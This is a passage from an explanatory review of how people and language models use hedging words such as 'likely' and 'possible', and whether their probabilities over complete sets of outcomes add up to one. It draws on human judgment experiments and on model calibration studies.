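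A second experiment used a cookie jar with 2 chocolate-chip cookies among 9. Verbal ratings of the chance of drawing a chocolate-chip cookie averaged 4.2 when the other seven cookies were all different and 3.1 when they were all oatmeal. The percentage estimates were nearly the same, at 25 and 24. Of the first three experiments, only this one found a reliably larger effect on verbal ratings than on percentages. The evidence that the other possible outcomes affect verbal ratings is therefore stronger than the evidence that they affect percentages less.

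The third experiment showed that people's choice of words depends on more than which outcome is most probable. A student called Randy cleans 30 of a university's 50 classrooms each week, so he is always the best guess for who cleaned a particular room. People still chose stronger words for Randy when four colleagues shared the other 20 rooms than when one colleague cleaned them all. The averages were 13.9 and 11.9 on a longer, 21-point scale. If "likely" simply meant "more probable than any rival", people should have chosen the same word in both cases. Their choice also seems to depend on how far the most probable outcome is ahead of its rivals.

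The same feeling can affect choices. Windschitl and Wells let 80 students choose between two raffles, each with 25 places and a $20 prize. In one raffle, a person named Kirk Way held seven places. The chance of winning was the same in both, but 65 percent of the students chose the other raffle, and many explained that Way was more likely to win than they were. In a hurricane scenario, people were less concerned about their own town when the map showed another likely target, but they were no less inclined to flee.

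Adding implausible alternatives can also make an outcome seem more likely, as Windschitl and Chambers found in *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment* (2004). They asked students how likely it was that pizza had come first in a survey of children's favorite dinners. The options were either pizza and hamburgers alone, or those two plus eggplant parmesan and grilled fish. Students answered on a scale from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 11 ("extremely likely") rather than in their own words. Across ten questions of this kind, adding two implausible options raised the average rating of the outcome in question from 8.55 to 9.37.

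Adding options to an exhaustive list can't make the existing options more probable, at least if the new options give no information about the old ones. Any probability given to fish must be taken from pizza or hamburgers. But when the students later rated every option, they rated both serious contenders higher if the list included the implausible options. Another group's average hypothetical bet also rose, from $3.36 to $3.77, while percentage estimates stayed at 67 to 69. Windschitl and Chambers suggest that pizza looks stronger next to eggplant. By the same reasoning, a driver might feel surer that the battery is at fault if the mechanic also mentioned a few implausible causes.

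### Felt certainty can rise on both sides

These experiments asked about one outcome at a time or varied the rivals. Windschitl's first experiment comes closer to testing whole sets directly, because half of the students chose a phrase for every outcome. Each story had two versions. In a story about a political award, both remaining candidates looked like strong contenders in one version, and neither did in the other. If more certainty about one candidate always meant an equal drop in certainty about the other, total certainty would be the same in both versions.

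The table shows the average totals, with each answer scored from 0 to 10. For the percentages, 10 stands for 100 percent.

| Story | Percentages, weak evidence | Percentages, strong evidence | Phrases, weak evidence | Phrases, strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award, two candidates | 9.9 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 12.4 |
| Profession, two options | 10.0 | 10.5 | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| Senate race, three outcomes | 11.5 | 12.6 | 16.9 | 19.2 |
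| Four suspects | 13.2 | 13.2 | 19.4 | 21.5 |

The scores only record the order of the phrases, and nobody knows which total would count as additive, so Windschitl warns against reading the last number as a total of 215 percent. The table does show that the verbal totals rose in all four stories when the evidence was strong, so students became surer of one outcome without becoming correspondingly less sure of the others. The rise was clearly larger for phrases than for percentages in the stories about the award and the suspects. The difference was borderline for the Senate race and not reliable for the profession.

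In another study that Windschitl describes, people's verbal probabilities did add up. Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick gave people 300 general-knowledge claims in two opposite versions, such as "The Monroe Doctrine was proclaimed before the Republican Party was founded" and the reverse. They converted the verbal answers into numbers by two methods, and with both methods the totals for opposite claims were nearly perfect on average. But any fact that supports one order of events counts against the other, so people have little room for separate feelings about the two claims. Evidence for one political candidate, by contrast, need not be about the other. The study also averaged over many items, which can hide errors in opposite directions.

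The bets about Sally and Pat make it harder to believe that the students in the award story were only using the phrases loosely. Half of the students chose between betting on "Sally is a politician" and "Pat is an elementary school teacher". The rest chose between "Sally is a journalist" and "Pat is a librarian". If Sally is more likely to be a politician than Pat is to be a teacher, she must be less likely to be a journalist than he is to be a librarian. A coherent person who preferred Sally in one pair would therefore prefer Pat in the other.

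Among students who bet before giving any percentages, 61 percent chose Sally in the first pair and 80 percent in the second. Each student saw only one pair, chosen at random. If the two groups were alike, at least 41 percent of students would have chosen Sally in both pairs had they seen both, because 61 and 80 add up to 141. Those choices are inconsistent with any coherent probabilities unless the students were indifferent between the bets.

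Asking for percentages first reduced the problem. Sally's shares fell to 47 and 68 percent, so the minimum fell from 41 to 15 percent. Windschitl also separately analysed the students whose percentages for the two people totalled exactly 100. Their bets imply a minimum of 28 percent when they bet first, and about 1 percent when they gave percentages first. These students knew the rule about totals, but it seems to have influenced their bets only after they had to use it. Additive percentages are weak evidence of coherent beliefs, mainly because asking for percentages may itself have produced the coherence.

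### What people call likely, possible and certain

In other studies, researchers show people a full set of outcomes with their frequencies and ask which outcomes a given word describes, rather than the usual question of which probability the word stands for. Teigen and colleagues did this for "likely" in six studies with 2,228 participants.

Several of the studies used a chart of possible costs for a Norwegian road. The highest bar, for 100 to 110 million pounds, held only 15 percent of the probability, but in one study 87.5 percent of people called this cost "likely". Costs below 80 million and above 130 million were slightly more probable, at 17 and 18 percent, but only about a quarter of people called each of them "likely". Under the official codebooks, nothing below 55 percent is "likely", so none of the four intervals in the question qualified, yet no participant called all four "not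 likely".

People might have applied the word to the best available option. To rule this out, Teigen and colleagues let other participants choose a "likely" interval as wide as they wanted. In one study, the average interval ran from 83 to 129 million, which covers almost 60 percent of the chart, close to the usual meaning of the word. But answers varied widely. Some people chose only the middle bar and gave it about as high a probability as others gave to intervals five times as wide. When the chart had percentages printed above the bars, 43 people still chose the middle bar alone as the "likely" costs. Only ten of them gave the printed 15 or 16 percent as its probability, and most gave more than 50 percent.

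The sea-level study is more useful for judging whole sets, because its three parts covered every outcome. People rated how much they agreed, from 1 to 5, with a statement calling each part "likely". The middle part, which had a 15 percent probability, averaged 4.20. The two ends averaged 3.38 and 3.52, although each was almost three times as probable. All three averages were above the neutral point of 3, so people leaned towards calling every part likely.

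Two other studies show whether the same person would call several outcomes "likely", which averages can't show. In one, 72 Norwegian students judged three separate cost intervals, and 18 of them called all three "probable". In the other, people saw the exam results of 100 students, where a score of 7 had a 25 percent chance and a score of 6 had a 20 percent chance. 62 percent of people called both scores "likely".

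This is a problem for every rule that allows only one "likely" outcome. Teigen and colleagues suggest that a "likely" amount is a typical or representative one, which we should expect more than unusual ones. A set can contain several typical members. The exam study supports this view, because the four lowest scores together also had a 25 percent chance, but only 20 percent of people called them "likely" as a group.

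The results were similar when the outcomes had no natural order from low to high, which matters because most lists of causes or diagnoses have none. In another version of the exam study, a student would get a question about one of eight countries. A question about the UK had a 25 percent chance, and 89 percent of people called it "likely". A question about Russia had a 20 percent chance, and 79 percent called it "likely".

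Teigen and colleagues cite earlier work by Teigen in which people called outcomes "probable" because all had the same chance, even though that chance was small. A runner in the leading group seems to have a good chance because an extra inch would be enough to win. A lottery player may have "a good chance" because nothing prevents the player's number from coming up. On this view, the words describe how easily an outcome could happen, regardless of how many others could happen just as easily.

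People tend to call the highest value in a range "possible" and the lowest "certain." Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, showed people how long a sample of laptop batteries had lasted. Only 10 percent had lasted 1.5 hours, the shortest time, and only 5 percent had lasted 3.5 hours, the longest. Across this and two similar scenarios, about three quarters of people completed "it is possible that" with the highest value, and slightly more completed "it is certain that" with the lowest.

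These answers would contradict each other if they described exact times, since a battery that will certainly last exactly 1.5 hours can't last 3.5. But most people added "at least" to the certain value and "up to" to the possible one when they had the choice. A battery that lasts 3.5 hours has also lasted at least 1.5, so the two statements overlap and their probabilities need not sum to one. A tester who treated the five battery times as separate outcomes would wrongly conclude that the speakers had contradicted themselves.

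This explanation can't apply to the car, since a failed battery doesn't include a failed starter motor. Juanchich and colleagues also tried unordered categories, such as the colour of a prize car, which had a 5 percent chance of being white, 10 percent red, 20 percent grey and 65 percent black. Across four such scenarios, 84 percent of people completed "it is possible that" with the most frequent category and 10 percent with the rarest. With "entirely possible", 25 percent chose the rarest, perhaps because the phrase is suited to reminding someone not to overlook something. Few people chose the categories in between.

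The preference for extreme values is specific to certain words. When Juanchich and colleagues replaced the word with "around a 50% chance", 92 percent of answers were in the middle of the range. In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes*, Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023) let people choose both the probability phrase and the number of hours, and only about 15 percent of their predictions concerned extreme values. People who choose their own wording and values mostly talk about what usually happens, so the earlier results don't show that ordinary forecasts focus on extremes.

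### Incoherent beliefs or a different kind of statement

These findings could mean that people's words express incoherent probabilities. They could also mean that people use the words to compare outcomes or draw attention to some of them, not to divide up 100 percent. The second explanation, often called the pragmatic view, accounts better for the choice of words, which is too regular to be mere confusion. People call typical outcomes "likely", and the word gets stronger as an outcome's lead over its closest rival grows. They often use "possible" for an upper limit.

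Poor arithmetic doesn't explain these choices either. In the exam study, people who read the chart correctly used "likely" the same way as people who made mistakes. Teigen and colleagues found no consistent relationship with education, and skill at reading graphs was unrelated to how wide a "likely" interval people chose.

But the pragmatic view can't explain everything. Betting on Sally doesn't require interpreting a word, yet the bets conflicted in much the same way as the verbal ratings. The implausible dinner options also raised bets. So some of the incoherence must lie in how sure people feel before they choose any words. The experiments with McKenzie's two diseases also support this, since the totals were wrong even when they were in percentages.

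The pragmatic view also doesn't easily explain the numbers people give afterwards. If "likely costs" only meant "typical costs", someone who chose the 16 percent bar could call it likely and still put its probability at 16 percent. Most people instead put it above 50 percent. Teigen and colleagues call this a double standard, because people use one rule to decide which outcomes are likely and another to say what "likely" means in numbers. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that being asked for a number makes people think of a yes-or-no question about whether the outcome will happen. Three such judgments about the same set of outcomes can easily total more than 100 percent.

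So a set of words that fails a codebook test is poor evidence that the speaker's probabilities are incoherent, especially when there are more than two outcomes. Teigen and colleagues argue that the usual conversion tables are valid only for events that either happen or don't. The IPCC's phrase "about as likely as not", for example, makes little sense for one of five candidates. Restricting the tables to two outcomes would remove many false alarms, but some doubt would remain, because the award story had only two candidates and students still became surer of both.

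For longer lists, a fairer test would include a human baseline. Researchers could give people the true probability of every outcome, say 40, 35 and 25 percent, and record the word they choose for each. If many people call the first two outcomes "likely", the same answer from a language model would match ordinary usage and would not be evidence that its estimates fail to add up.

Ordinary usage can still mislead. If a mechanic says the battery is the "likely" cause of a fault only because it is the best guess, at 40 percent, a driver who takes the word to mean 70 percent may buy a new battery even though there is a 60 percent chance that the cause is something else.

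## What numbers models attach to hedging words

Language models read hedging words as well as write them, for example when they turn a research report into a headline. So before adding up a model's hedging words, we need to know what numbers the model itself attaches to them.

Early language models could barely tell hedging words apart. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) tested GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two small models from 2019, on pairs of sentences that differed only in the hedging word. One word matched the probability that people had given to the statement, and the other was at least 40 percentage points off. GPT-2 scored the right sentence higher 46 percent of the time and RoBERTa 53 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, and people got about 90. Another task tested whether the models could combine hedging words,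 for example by recognizing that two events aren't likely to happen together if one of them is impossible. RoBERTa got 63 percent on the simpler version, and 98 percent after training on similar examples. So a small model could learn the words but hadn't learned them from ordinary text.

### Single words

Recent models can put hedging words in order without special training. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, ranging from small ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, ten times each about 11 expressions. The prompt specified that higher numbers mean more likely, because some models had reversed the scale in preliminary trials. On average, the models ranked the words as people do, and their numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost perfectly matched people's. For the words in between, the models gave higher numbers than people. The difference was largest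 for "possible", at about 51 for models and 37 for people, and the numbers also varied most between models for this word.

Whether the models' numbers are too high depends on which people we compare them with. Petridis and colleagues use averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled in 1990 from 20 earlier studies, and they acknowledge that readers may have changed since. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports a newer survey, in which the summary value for "possible" is 60, above the models' average.

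In a second condition, the models had to explain their numbers. Most then gave steadier answers, but the models agreed with each other no more than before. But several models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, gave scattered numbers for "possible" once they had to give reasons, though they had given nearly constant answers for almost every other word. The scatter would fit the two senses of "possible" that divide human readers, but Petridis and colleagues didn't test whether the answers form two clusters. Some explanations were confused. The small model gpt-oss-20b once rated "almost certain" at 1 percent because it had estimated how often the prompt's odd punctuation would turn up in ordinary text.

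Because words rarely appear alone, other researchers put them in sentences. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared five models with a survey of 123 people on 17 expressions. GPT-3.5's answers differed reliably from people's for 11 expressions and GPT-4's for 12. GPT-4's median was 15 points away from people's for "likely" and 10 points away for "unlikely", but it matched theirs for "almost certain" and "about even". The study has since appeared in *npj Complexity*, and Ballon, in *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, reports that the count is now 13 of 17. Ballon also reports that people take "likely" to mean roughly two-thirds, while GPT-4 often puts it closer to four-fifths.

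The language of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. When Tang and colleagues translated their sentences into Chinese, GPT-3.5's median for "we doubt" moved by 65 points and GPT-4's by 40. The translated phrase may not mean quite the same thing, but we can't assume that a codebook for a model's English will work for its Chinese.

Tang and colleagues showed the model a statement such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked how probable the model thought an earlier launch was. This doesn't isolate the meaning of "probably", because a sensible answer could also draw on what the model expects of launches in general. Belem and colleagues asked what a named speaker believes, and chose statements that nobody could check, such as whether someone's boss has two pets. Under these conditions, 7 of 10 models agreed with the human majority better than an individual person typically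 did. GPT-4's averages for the words were 4.6 points from the human averages, compared with 8.9 for an individual person and 21.4 for the small model OLMo 7B.

So a good model can be a better guide to the average reader than one randomly chosen reader. It's a poor substitute for a sample of readers, because the models' answers clustered on a few numbers while people's answers were more spread out. To learn what share of readers would find a set of words coherent, a tester still has to ask people.

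### Numbers fitted to correct answers

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, GPT-4o's number for "likely" is 0.000, compared with 0.655 for people. Its number for "very likely" is 0.355, compared with 0.853. If these numbers reflected how the model interprets the words, three causes that it called "likely" would have a total probability of zero.

GPT-4o answered science questions using hedging words, and an algorithm then looked for the number for each word that best predicted whether the answers were right. A value of zero for "likely" means that the answers containing it tended to be wrong. GPT-4o was not asked what the words mean, and a model could define "likely" as about 70 percent and still use it in wrong answers.

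The values also look unreliable. "Can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all have exactly 0.355, which suggests that the algorithm had few answers to work from for each. It also pulls the values of similar phrases towards each other, and apparently measures similarity by shared runs of three letters. On that measure, "likely" is closer to "unlikely" than to "very likely". These numbers may help to predict which answers are correct, which was their purpose, but they shouldn't be used to convert hedging words into numbers for adding up outcomes.

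### Opposites that fall short of 100

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether the average numbers for words with opposite meanings add up to 100. They added the averages for each pair and subtracted 100 to get what they call the complementarity gap, which is zero if the two averages sum to exactly 100.

| Pair | Gap in people | Gap in models | Spread across models (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
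| likely and unlikely | −15 | −4.29 | 5.37 |
| probable and improbable | −16 | −8.75 | 6.91 |
| very likely and very unlikely | −7 | −4.26 | 2.89 |
| certain and impossible | −2 | −0.07 | 1.24 |

Petridis and colleagues call these shortfalls "sub-additivity", the reverse of Tversky and Koehler's use of the term, which refers to totals above 100.

More importantly, a gap of this kind doesn't show incoherence. Probabilities must sum to one across the outcomes of a single event, but here the model has only given the usual meanings of two words, without reference to any event. Suppose a speaker uses "likely" for anything from 60 to 90 percent and "unlikely" for anything from 5 to 35. The midpoints, 75 and 20, add up to 95, so the gap is −5. The speaker can still call a 70 percent chance of rain "likely" and the remaining 30 percent chance of a dry day "unlikely". If the chance of rain is 62 percent,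 the speaker isn't contradicting themselves but needs another phrase for the dry day, because 38 percent is too high for "unlikely".

In the British government's yardstick, "likely" and "unlikely" also add up to less than 100 percent. The midpoints of their ranges are 65 and 30 percent, which gives a gap of −5 points, slightly larger than the models' gap for the same words.

A gap of zero doesn't show coherence either, because a model could assign 80 to "likely" and 20 to "unlikely" and still label both outcomes of a coin flip "likely".

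The human gap also varies. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists the values from Belem and colleagues' survey, where "likely" is 80 and "unlikely" is 25. These sum to 105, so the gap is +5 instead of −15. "Very likely" and "very unlikely" are 90 and 10, so their gap disappears.

Models have smaller gaps than people for all four pairs in the table. A simpler explanation than greater coherence is that models give higher numbers to both words in a pair. "Likely" and "unlikely" together come to almost 11 points more in models than in the older surveys. This brings the total closer to 100 because the human total was below it. In a longer list, the same upward shift would add a few points for every outcome and push the total further from 100. These figures are averages, and the models differ. For "unlikely" and "likely", the spread across models is larger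 than the gap, so a few of the 19 probably have totals above 100.

Wang and colleagues used opposite words in cases where both describe the same event. They first inferred the numbers that seven models attached to 14 words from the models' choices, instead of asking for numbers. Each model chose between a lottery with a stated chance of winning and one whose chance was given only as a word, such as "likely". If a model picked each about half the time when the stated chance was 75 percent, then "likely" meant 75 percent to that model. The order of the words was largely the same across models, but the numbers differed.

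Wang and colleagues then rewrote lotteries with two possible prizes, replacing the two percentages with words that had matching values. Since the values of two words don't necessarily add up to 100, they scaled each pair proportionally to total 100. The human values for "likely" and "unlikely", 80 and 25, would become about 76 and 24. Most models' appetite for risk stayed fairly stable, but their sensitivity to losses and the weight they gave to probabilities changed considerably. The researchers conclude that models don't treat a word and its matching number as interchangeable. Part of the change may come from the rescaling, because the analysis would treat "likely" as 76 even if a model read it as 80.

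### From a number to a word and back

A codebook describes a model well only if the model uses the same one for writing as for reading. To test whether models do this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that describes it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. The difference between the two numbers is the round-trip error. Each model made 150 round trips.

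A model that returns only a few different numbers has to round, so some error is unavoidable. With *k* evenly spaced numbers, the average error can't be lower than 25/*k*. A model that always answers 50 has an average error of 25.

| Model | Different numbers returned | Lowest possible error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.78 | 6.02 |
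| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 |
| Llama3-8B | 12 | 2.08 | 27.71 |

The bottom three models and Qwen-14B did worse than answering 50 every time would have. For Mistral-7B, Petridis and colleagues couldn't rule out that the returned numbers were unrelated to the original ones. Larger models mostly did better than smaller ones of the same family. For example, the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 had an error of 7.61, compared with 20.69 for the 8-billion version.

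Suppose GPT-5.5 assigns three causes probabilities that add up to 100%, puts them into words, and then converts the words back into numbers. If each number is off by about 4.5 points on average, the total will be off by at most 13.5 points on average, and by less when errors in opposite directions cancel. For the weakest models, the same limit is about 80 points, so their words preserve very little of the original probabilities.

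For longer lists, it matters whether the errors cancel, and the published averages don't show this because they ignore direction. Ten upward errors of 4.5 points each would raise a total by 45 points. The test also used numbers drawn evenly from the whole scale, whereas most items on a long list of diagnoses have low probabilities. Round-trip error also doesn't measure how human readers interpret the words, since a model that described 90 percent as "unlikely" and then read "unlikely" as 90 percent would get a perfect score.

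### Higher numbers for statements the model believes

A codebook also gives a word the same value whatever it describes, but Belem and colleagues found that models often don't. In one example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two reports with the same structure. In the first, scientists believed it "probable" that human activities are the main driver of climate change, and ChatGPT wrote that scientists had concluded this. In the second, they believed it "probable" that early vaccination increases the chances of autism, and ChatGPT wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". ChatGPT's wording reflected what it took to be true as well as what the scientists had said.

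Belem and colleagues tested whether a statement's truth affects the number models attach to a hedging word. They used 60 statements about well-known facts, half of them true and half false. For example, a speaker might believe it "likely" that Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa, or "likely" that Tintoretto did. Models and people were asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was, so the right answer depends only on the hedging word. But the six models that had come closest to human readings gave answers averaging 7 points lower for the false statements. The difference was much smaller for people. For "possible", the models' difference was 49.5 points.

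Nearly all the models showed the same pattern on another 400 statements about school science, with differences of about 6 to 17 points. The bias persisted when Belem and colleagues considered the full range of answers a model might give, not just the most probable one.

This matters for totals because the outcomes in an exhaustive set can't all be true. Suppose a model reads a word *h* points higher for an outcome it believes than for one it disbelieves, and a neutral reading lies halfway between. If the model believes exactly one of *n* outcomes, that reading goes up by *h*/2 and the other *n* − 1 go down by *h*/2, so the total changes by

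−(*n* − 2)*h*/2

With two outcomes the changes cancel, so a test on pairs would miss the bias. At the average difference of 7 points, the total falls by 3.5 points for a set of three outcomes and by 28 for a set of ten.

For "possible", the effect is large even in a short list. Three causes that are each "possible" total 153 at the models' average of 51. The total for the same list from the same writer drops to about 128 if the model reading it believes one of the causes and *h* is 49.5. If the model believes none of them because it suspects a fourth cause, each reading is almost 25 points below the average and the total is about 79.

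This illustration is rough because it combines an average from 2026 models with a bias measured in 2024 models. The bias may also be weaker for real diagnoses and forecasts, where a model has no firm belief about which outcome is true. Still, the bias is a good reason not to let a model convert hedging words into numbers while it can see the outcomes they describe. A tester could remove the outcomes first or use a fixed codebook.

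### Adding up three words

We can use these averages to calculate totals for several sets of three outcomes. The table uses the models' averages from Petridis and colleagues, the older surveys they compare the models with, and the values from Belem and colleagues' survey. A dash means the published averages don't cover that set.

| Words for the three outcomes | Models | People, older surveys | People, 2024 survey |
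|---|---|---|---|
| likely, possible, unlikely | 147 | 122 | 165 |
| very likely, possible, very unlikely | 147 | 130 | 160 |
| probable, possible, improbable | 142 | 121 | – |
| likely, even chance, unlikely | 146 | 135 | – |
| likely, unlikely, unlikely | – | – | 130 |
| likely, very unlikely, very unlikely | – | – | 100 |

In the first three rows, which cover models and the older surveys, the totals exceed 100 only because of "possible". "Likely" and "unlikely" alone total between 84 and 96. If "possible" only means "above zero", the third outcome can have the remaining probability, and all three sets are coherent. In the 2024 survey, "likely" and "unlikely" already total 105, but "possible" still accounts for 60 of the 65 points above 100.

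The fourth row shows that the averages can be misleading. Models give "possible" and "even chance" nearly the same number, so the first and fourth sets have nearly the same total, but only the first can describe a real situation. If one cause has an even chance, the other two share the remaining half, so neither can be more likely than not.

Totals can be high even without "possible". One "likely" and two "unlikely" outcomes add up to 130, although the ranges in the American intelligence codebook are wide enough to allow this combination. The last set totals exactly 100, but only because its values happen to be 80, 10 and 10. Replacing "likely" with "very likely" would raise the total to 110.

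### Tests on complete sets of outcomes

All these totals combine readings of separate words. A direct test would have a model describe every outcome in an exhaustive set and then check the words against each other. Tang and colleagues did this for sets of two outcomes. They gave GPT-4 a list of 20 heights and asked it to choose from either three or five phrases to complete a sentence about whether the next height would be below 99. In a separate prompt, they asked whether it would be above 99. The pair is not quite exhaustive, because it leaves out a height of exactly 99. They made 180 such pairs, using test scores and sound levels as well as heights.

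A pair of answers counted as consistent if it matched "almost certainly" with "almost certainly not", "likely" with "unlikely", or "maybe" with "maybe". Random choices would be consistent 20 percent of the time with five phrases and 33 percent with three. GPT-4 did well above chance, and better with five phrases than with three. When Tang and colleagues told it to compute the probability first, its words fitted the data better, but its pairs didn't become reliably more consistent.

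The scoring has a flaw that makes these results hard to interpret. In the published example, 12 of the 20 heights are below 99 and 8 are above, so the probabilities are 60 and 40 percent. According to the ranges that Tang and colleagues use elsewhere in the same study, the right words are "maybe" for 60 percent and "unlikely" for 40 percent. A model that chose both correctly would fail the consistency test, because "maybe" and "unlikely" aren't on the list of matching pairs, but a model that always answered "maybe" would pass every pair. If the tester also reported how often the words matched the data, the range test would avoid failing correct answers and would give less credit for uninformative ones.

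No published study appears to have run such a test with three or more outcomes, the point at which people's judgments start to exceed 100 percent. Tang and colleagues' design would be easy to extend. In the same list, 40 percent of the heights are below 95, 30 percent are between 95 and 104, and 30 percent are 105 or more. Under Tang and colleagues' ranges, "unlikely" is the right word for all three groups. A model that called the lowest group "likely" because it is the largest would be doing what people did with the road costs. A test with only two groups could not show this, because the larger group always holds at least half of the heights.

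## Totals when a model judges each outcome separately

Researchers have tested whether numerical probabilities add up across three or more outcomes by asking a model about each outcome in a separate question and summing its answers. The results matter for hedging words too, because if a model accurately translates its probabilities into words, errors in the probabilities carry over. Suppose a model puts the chance of a dead battery at 0.7 and, in a separate answer, the chance of a failed starter motor at 0.6. Under the ICD 203 ranges, both are "likely", which can't be true of two mutually exclusive causes.

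Each hedging word covers a wide range of probabilities, though, so only fairly large errors in the total show up in the wording. For example, probabilities of 0.60, 0.32 and 0.22 add up to 1.14, but in ICD 203 terms they become "likely", "unlikely" and "unlikely", which passes the range test.

All of this assumes that a model has judgments to translate. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, find that describing highly capable models as holding beliefs is useful, and that inferred beliefs generally predict outputs better in more capable models. So the assumption is safer for strong models than for weak ones.

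### Ten questions about three labels

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test, on 160 items. In 100 of them, a model read two sentences and judged whether the first makes the second definitely true, definitely false or neither. In the other 60, it read passages from medical research and judged whether the answer they support to a question is yes, no or uncertain. Each item had three possible labels, and every question put to the model repeated their definitions and stated that exactly one applies.

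For each label, the model got three yes/no questions: whether the label is X, whether it is not X, and whether it is one of the other two. A tenth question asked which label applies. If *s*, *n* and *d* are the probabilities of "yes" to the three kinds of question, coherent answers must satisfy

*s* + *n* = 1, *s* + *d* = 1 and *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ = 1

Li and colleagues put these questions to Qwen3.8-27B and to Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe built to return probabilities instead of text. They sent each question in a separate request, so neither model had access to its other answers. The total of Jev's probabilities for the three labels averaged 1.14 and exceeded one on 159 of the 160 items. The total of Qwen's token probabilities averaged 0.71 and was below one on 132 items.

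The table also covers the 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. Qwen's verbalized total for three labels is calculated from published averages.

| | Jev | Qwen, token | Qwen, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total for three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | about 1.03 |
| Average total for a statement and its negation | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Average distance of that pair from one | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
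| Pairs with both answers above one half | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both answers below one half | 1 | 196 | 10 |

The verbalized total is about 0.91 for the sentence pairs and about 1.22 for the medical questions. The overall total of 1.03 is close to 1 because these errors partly cancel.

If "likely" means a probability above one half and "unlikely" means one below it, the last two rows count the pairs that would contradict each other in words. There are 32 such pairs for Jev, 57 for Qwen's verbalized probabilities and 200 for its token probabilities. In nearly all of the 200, both the statement and its negation would be "unlikely". For the label "entailment", which means that the second sentence is definitely true, Qwen's average token probability was 0.11 for the label and only 0.42 for its absence.

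Qwen's verbalized answers took only eight different values, and 70 percent of them were either 0.95 or 0.05. With so few values, the total for a set of three labels is either close to 1 or far from it. One 0.95 and two 0.05s add up to 1.05, but two 0.95s and one 0.05 add up to 1.95. Pairs show the same pattern. Totals for verbalized pairs differed from 1 by more than 0.1 less often than Jev's did (11.9 percent against 19.0 percent), but their average error was about twice as large. Hedging words also express only a handful of levels of confidence, so they may well produce rare but large errors too.

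### Checking for confidence and noise

A model that always answers near 0 or 1 has little room to miss a total of 1. If it gives a statement 0.98 and the negation 0.03, the total is off by only 0.01, however poor its judgment. Jev might therefore look more coherent than Qwen only because it is more confident. To check this, Li and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the two models' probabilities for the statement differed by at most 0.10. On these 253 pairs, the average miss was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen's token probabilities. This gap of 0.229 was as large as in the full set.

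Jev gives slightly different answers to identical requests, but this noise is too small to explain its miss. Its two answers to the same question differed by 0.012 on average. A perfectly coherent system with that much noise would miss the correct total by about 0.013 on a pair, and Jev's miss is about five times as large. Any trouble Qwen has with double negatives such as "not contradiction" doesn't seem to explain the gap between the models either, since the gap grew to 0.328 without the labels that produce them.

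Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one wording of each question, and wording clearly affects the answers. "Not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event here, yet Jev's answers to the two differed by 0.060 on average, which is almost as large as the error in its totals for a statement and its negation. Part of that error may therefore come from the phrasing. Phrasing is less of a concern for the total of 1.14, because the three questions behind it differ only in the label.

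Jev's errors on pairs were also largest where its answers were least certain, which is where a hedge is needed. Its average error was 0.142 when its probability for the statement was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when the probability was within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Qwen's token probabilities were about equally bad across the whole range.

### A pull towards one half

Exactly one of the three labels applies, so whichever it is, coherent answers to the three "is it X?" questions must average one third, and coherent answers to the other two kinds of question must average two thirds. Li and colleagues used these averages to find out which questions cause the errors.

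| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, token | Qwen, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it X? | 0.333 | +0.047 | −0.095 | +0.009 |
| Is it not X? | 0.667 | +0.007 | −0.169 | +0.046 |
| Is it Y or Z? | 0.667 | −0.043 | −0.232 | not asked |

Jev gives single labels an average probability of 0.380, which is 0.047 above one third, so its totals across three labels exceed one by about 0.14. The same excess explains most of the error on its negation pairs. Qwen's verbalized pairs are too high by the same amount as Jev's, but mostly because of its answers to the negated question.

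Jev's design isn't public, and Li and colleagues don't propose a mechanism. But the numbers closely match the noise formula that Costello and Watts proposed for people, in which an error rate *d* moves every estimate towards one half and three outcomes total 1 + *d*. A total of 1.14 gives *d* = 0.14. "Y or Z" should then average 0.62, and Jev's average is 0.624. This match is a real check on the formula, because *d* was estimated only from the total for single labels. The formula also adds the same excess to every set of three, however the probabilities are spread, which would explain why all but one of the 160 totals were above one.

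The formula doesn't fit the negated questions. "Not X" should also average 0.62, but Jev's average is 0.67, so something about the word "not" seems to raise its answers.

If the pull towards one half works the same way on longer lists, the probabilities of ten possible diagnoses would total about 2.1. This is an extrapolation, because the test used at most three labels. A total that high would affect hedging words much more than the excess of 0.14 does, because the pull raises even a negligible diagnosis to about 0.14, and a list of ten can include many negligible diagnoses.

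### An earlier link to human judgment

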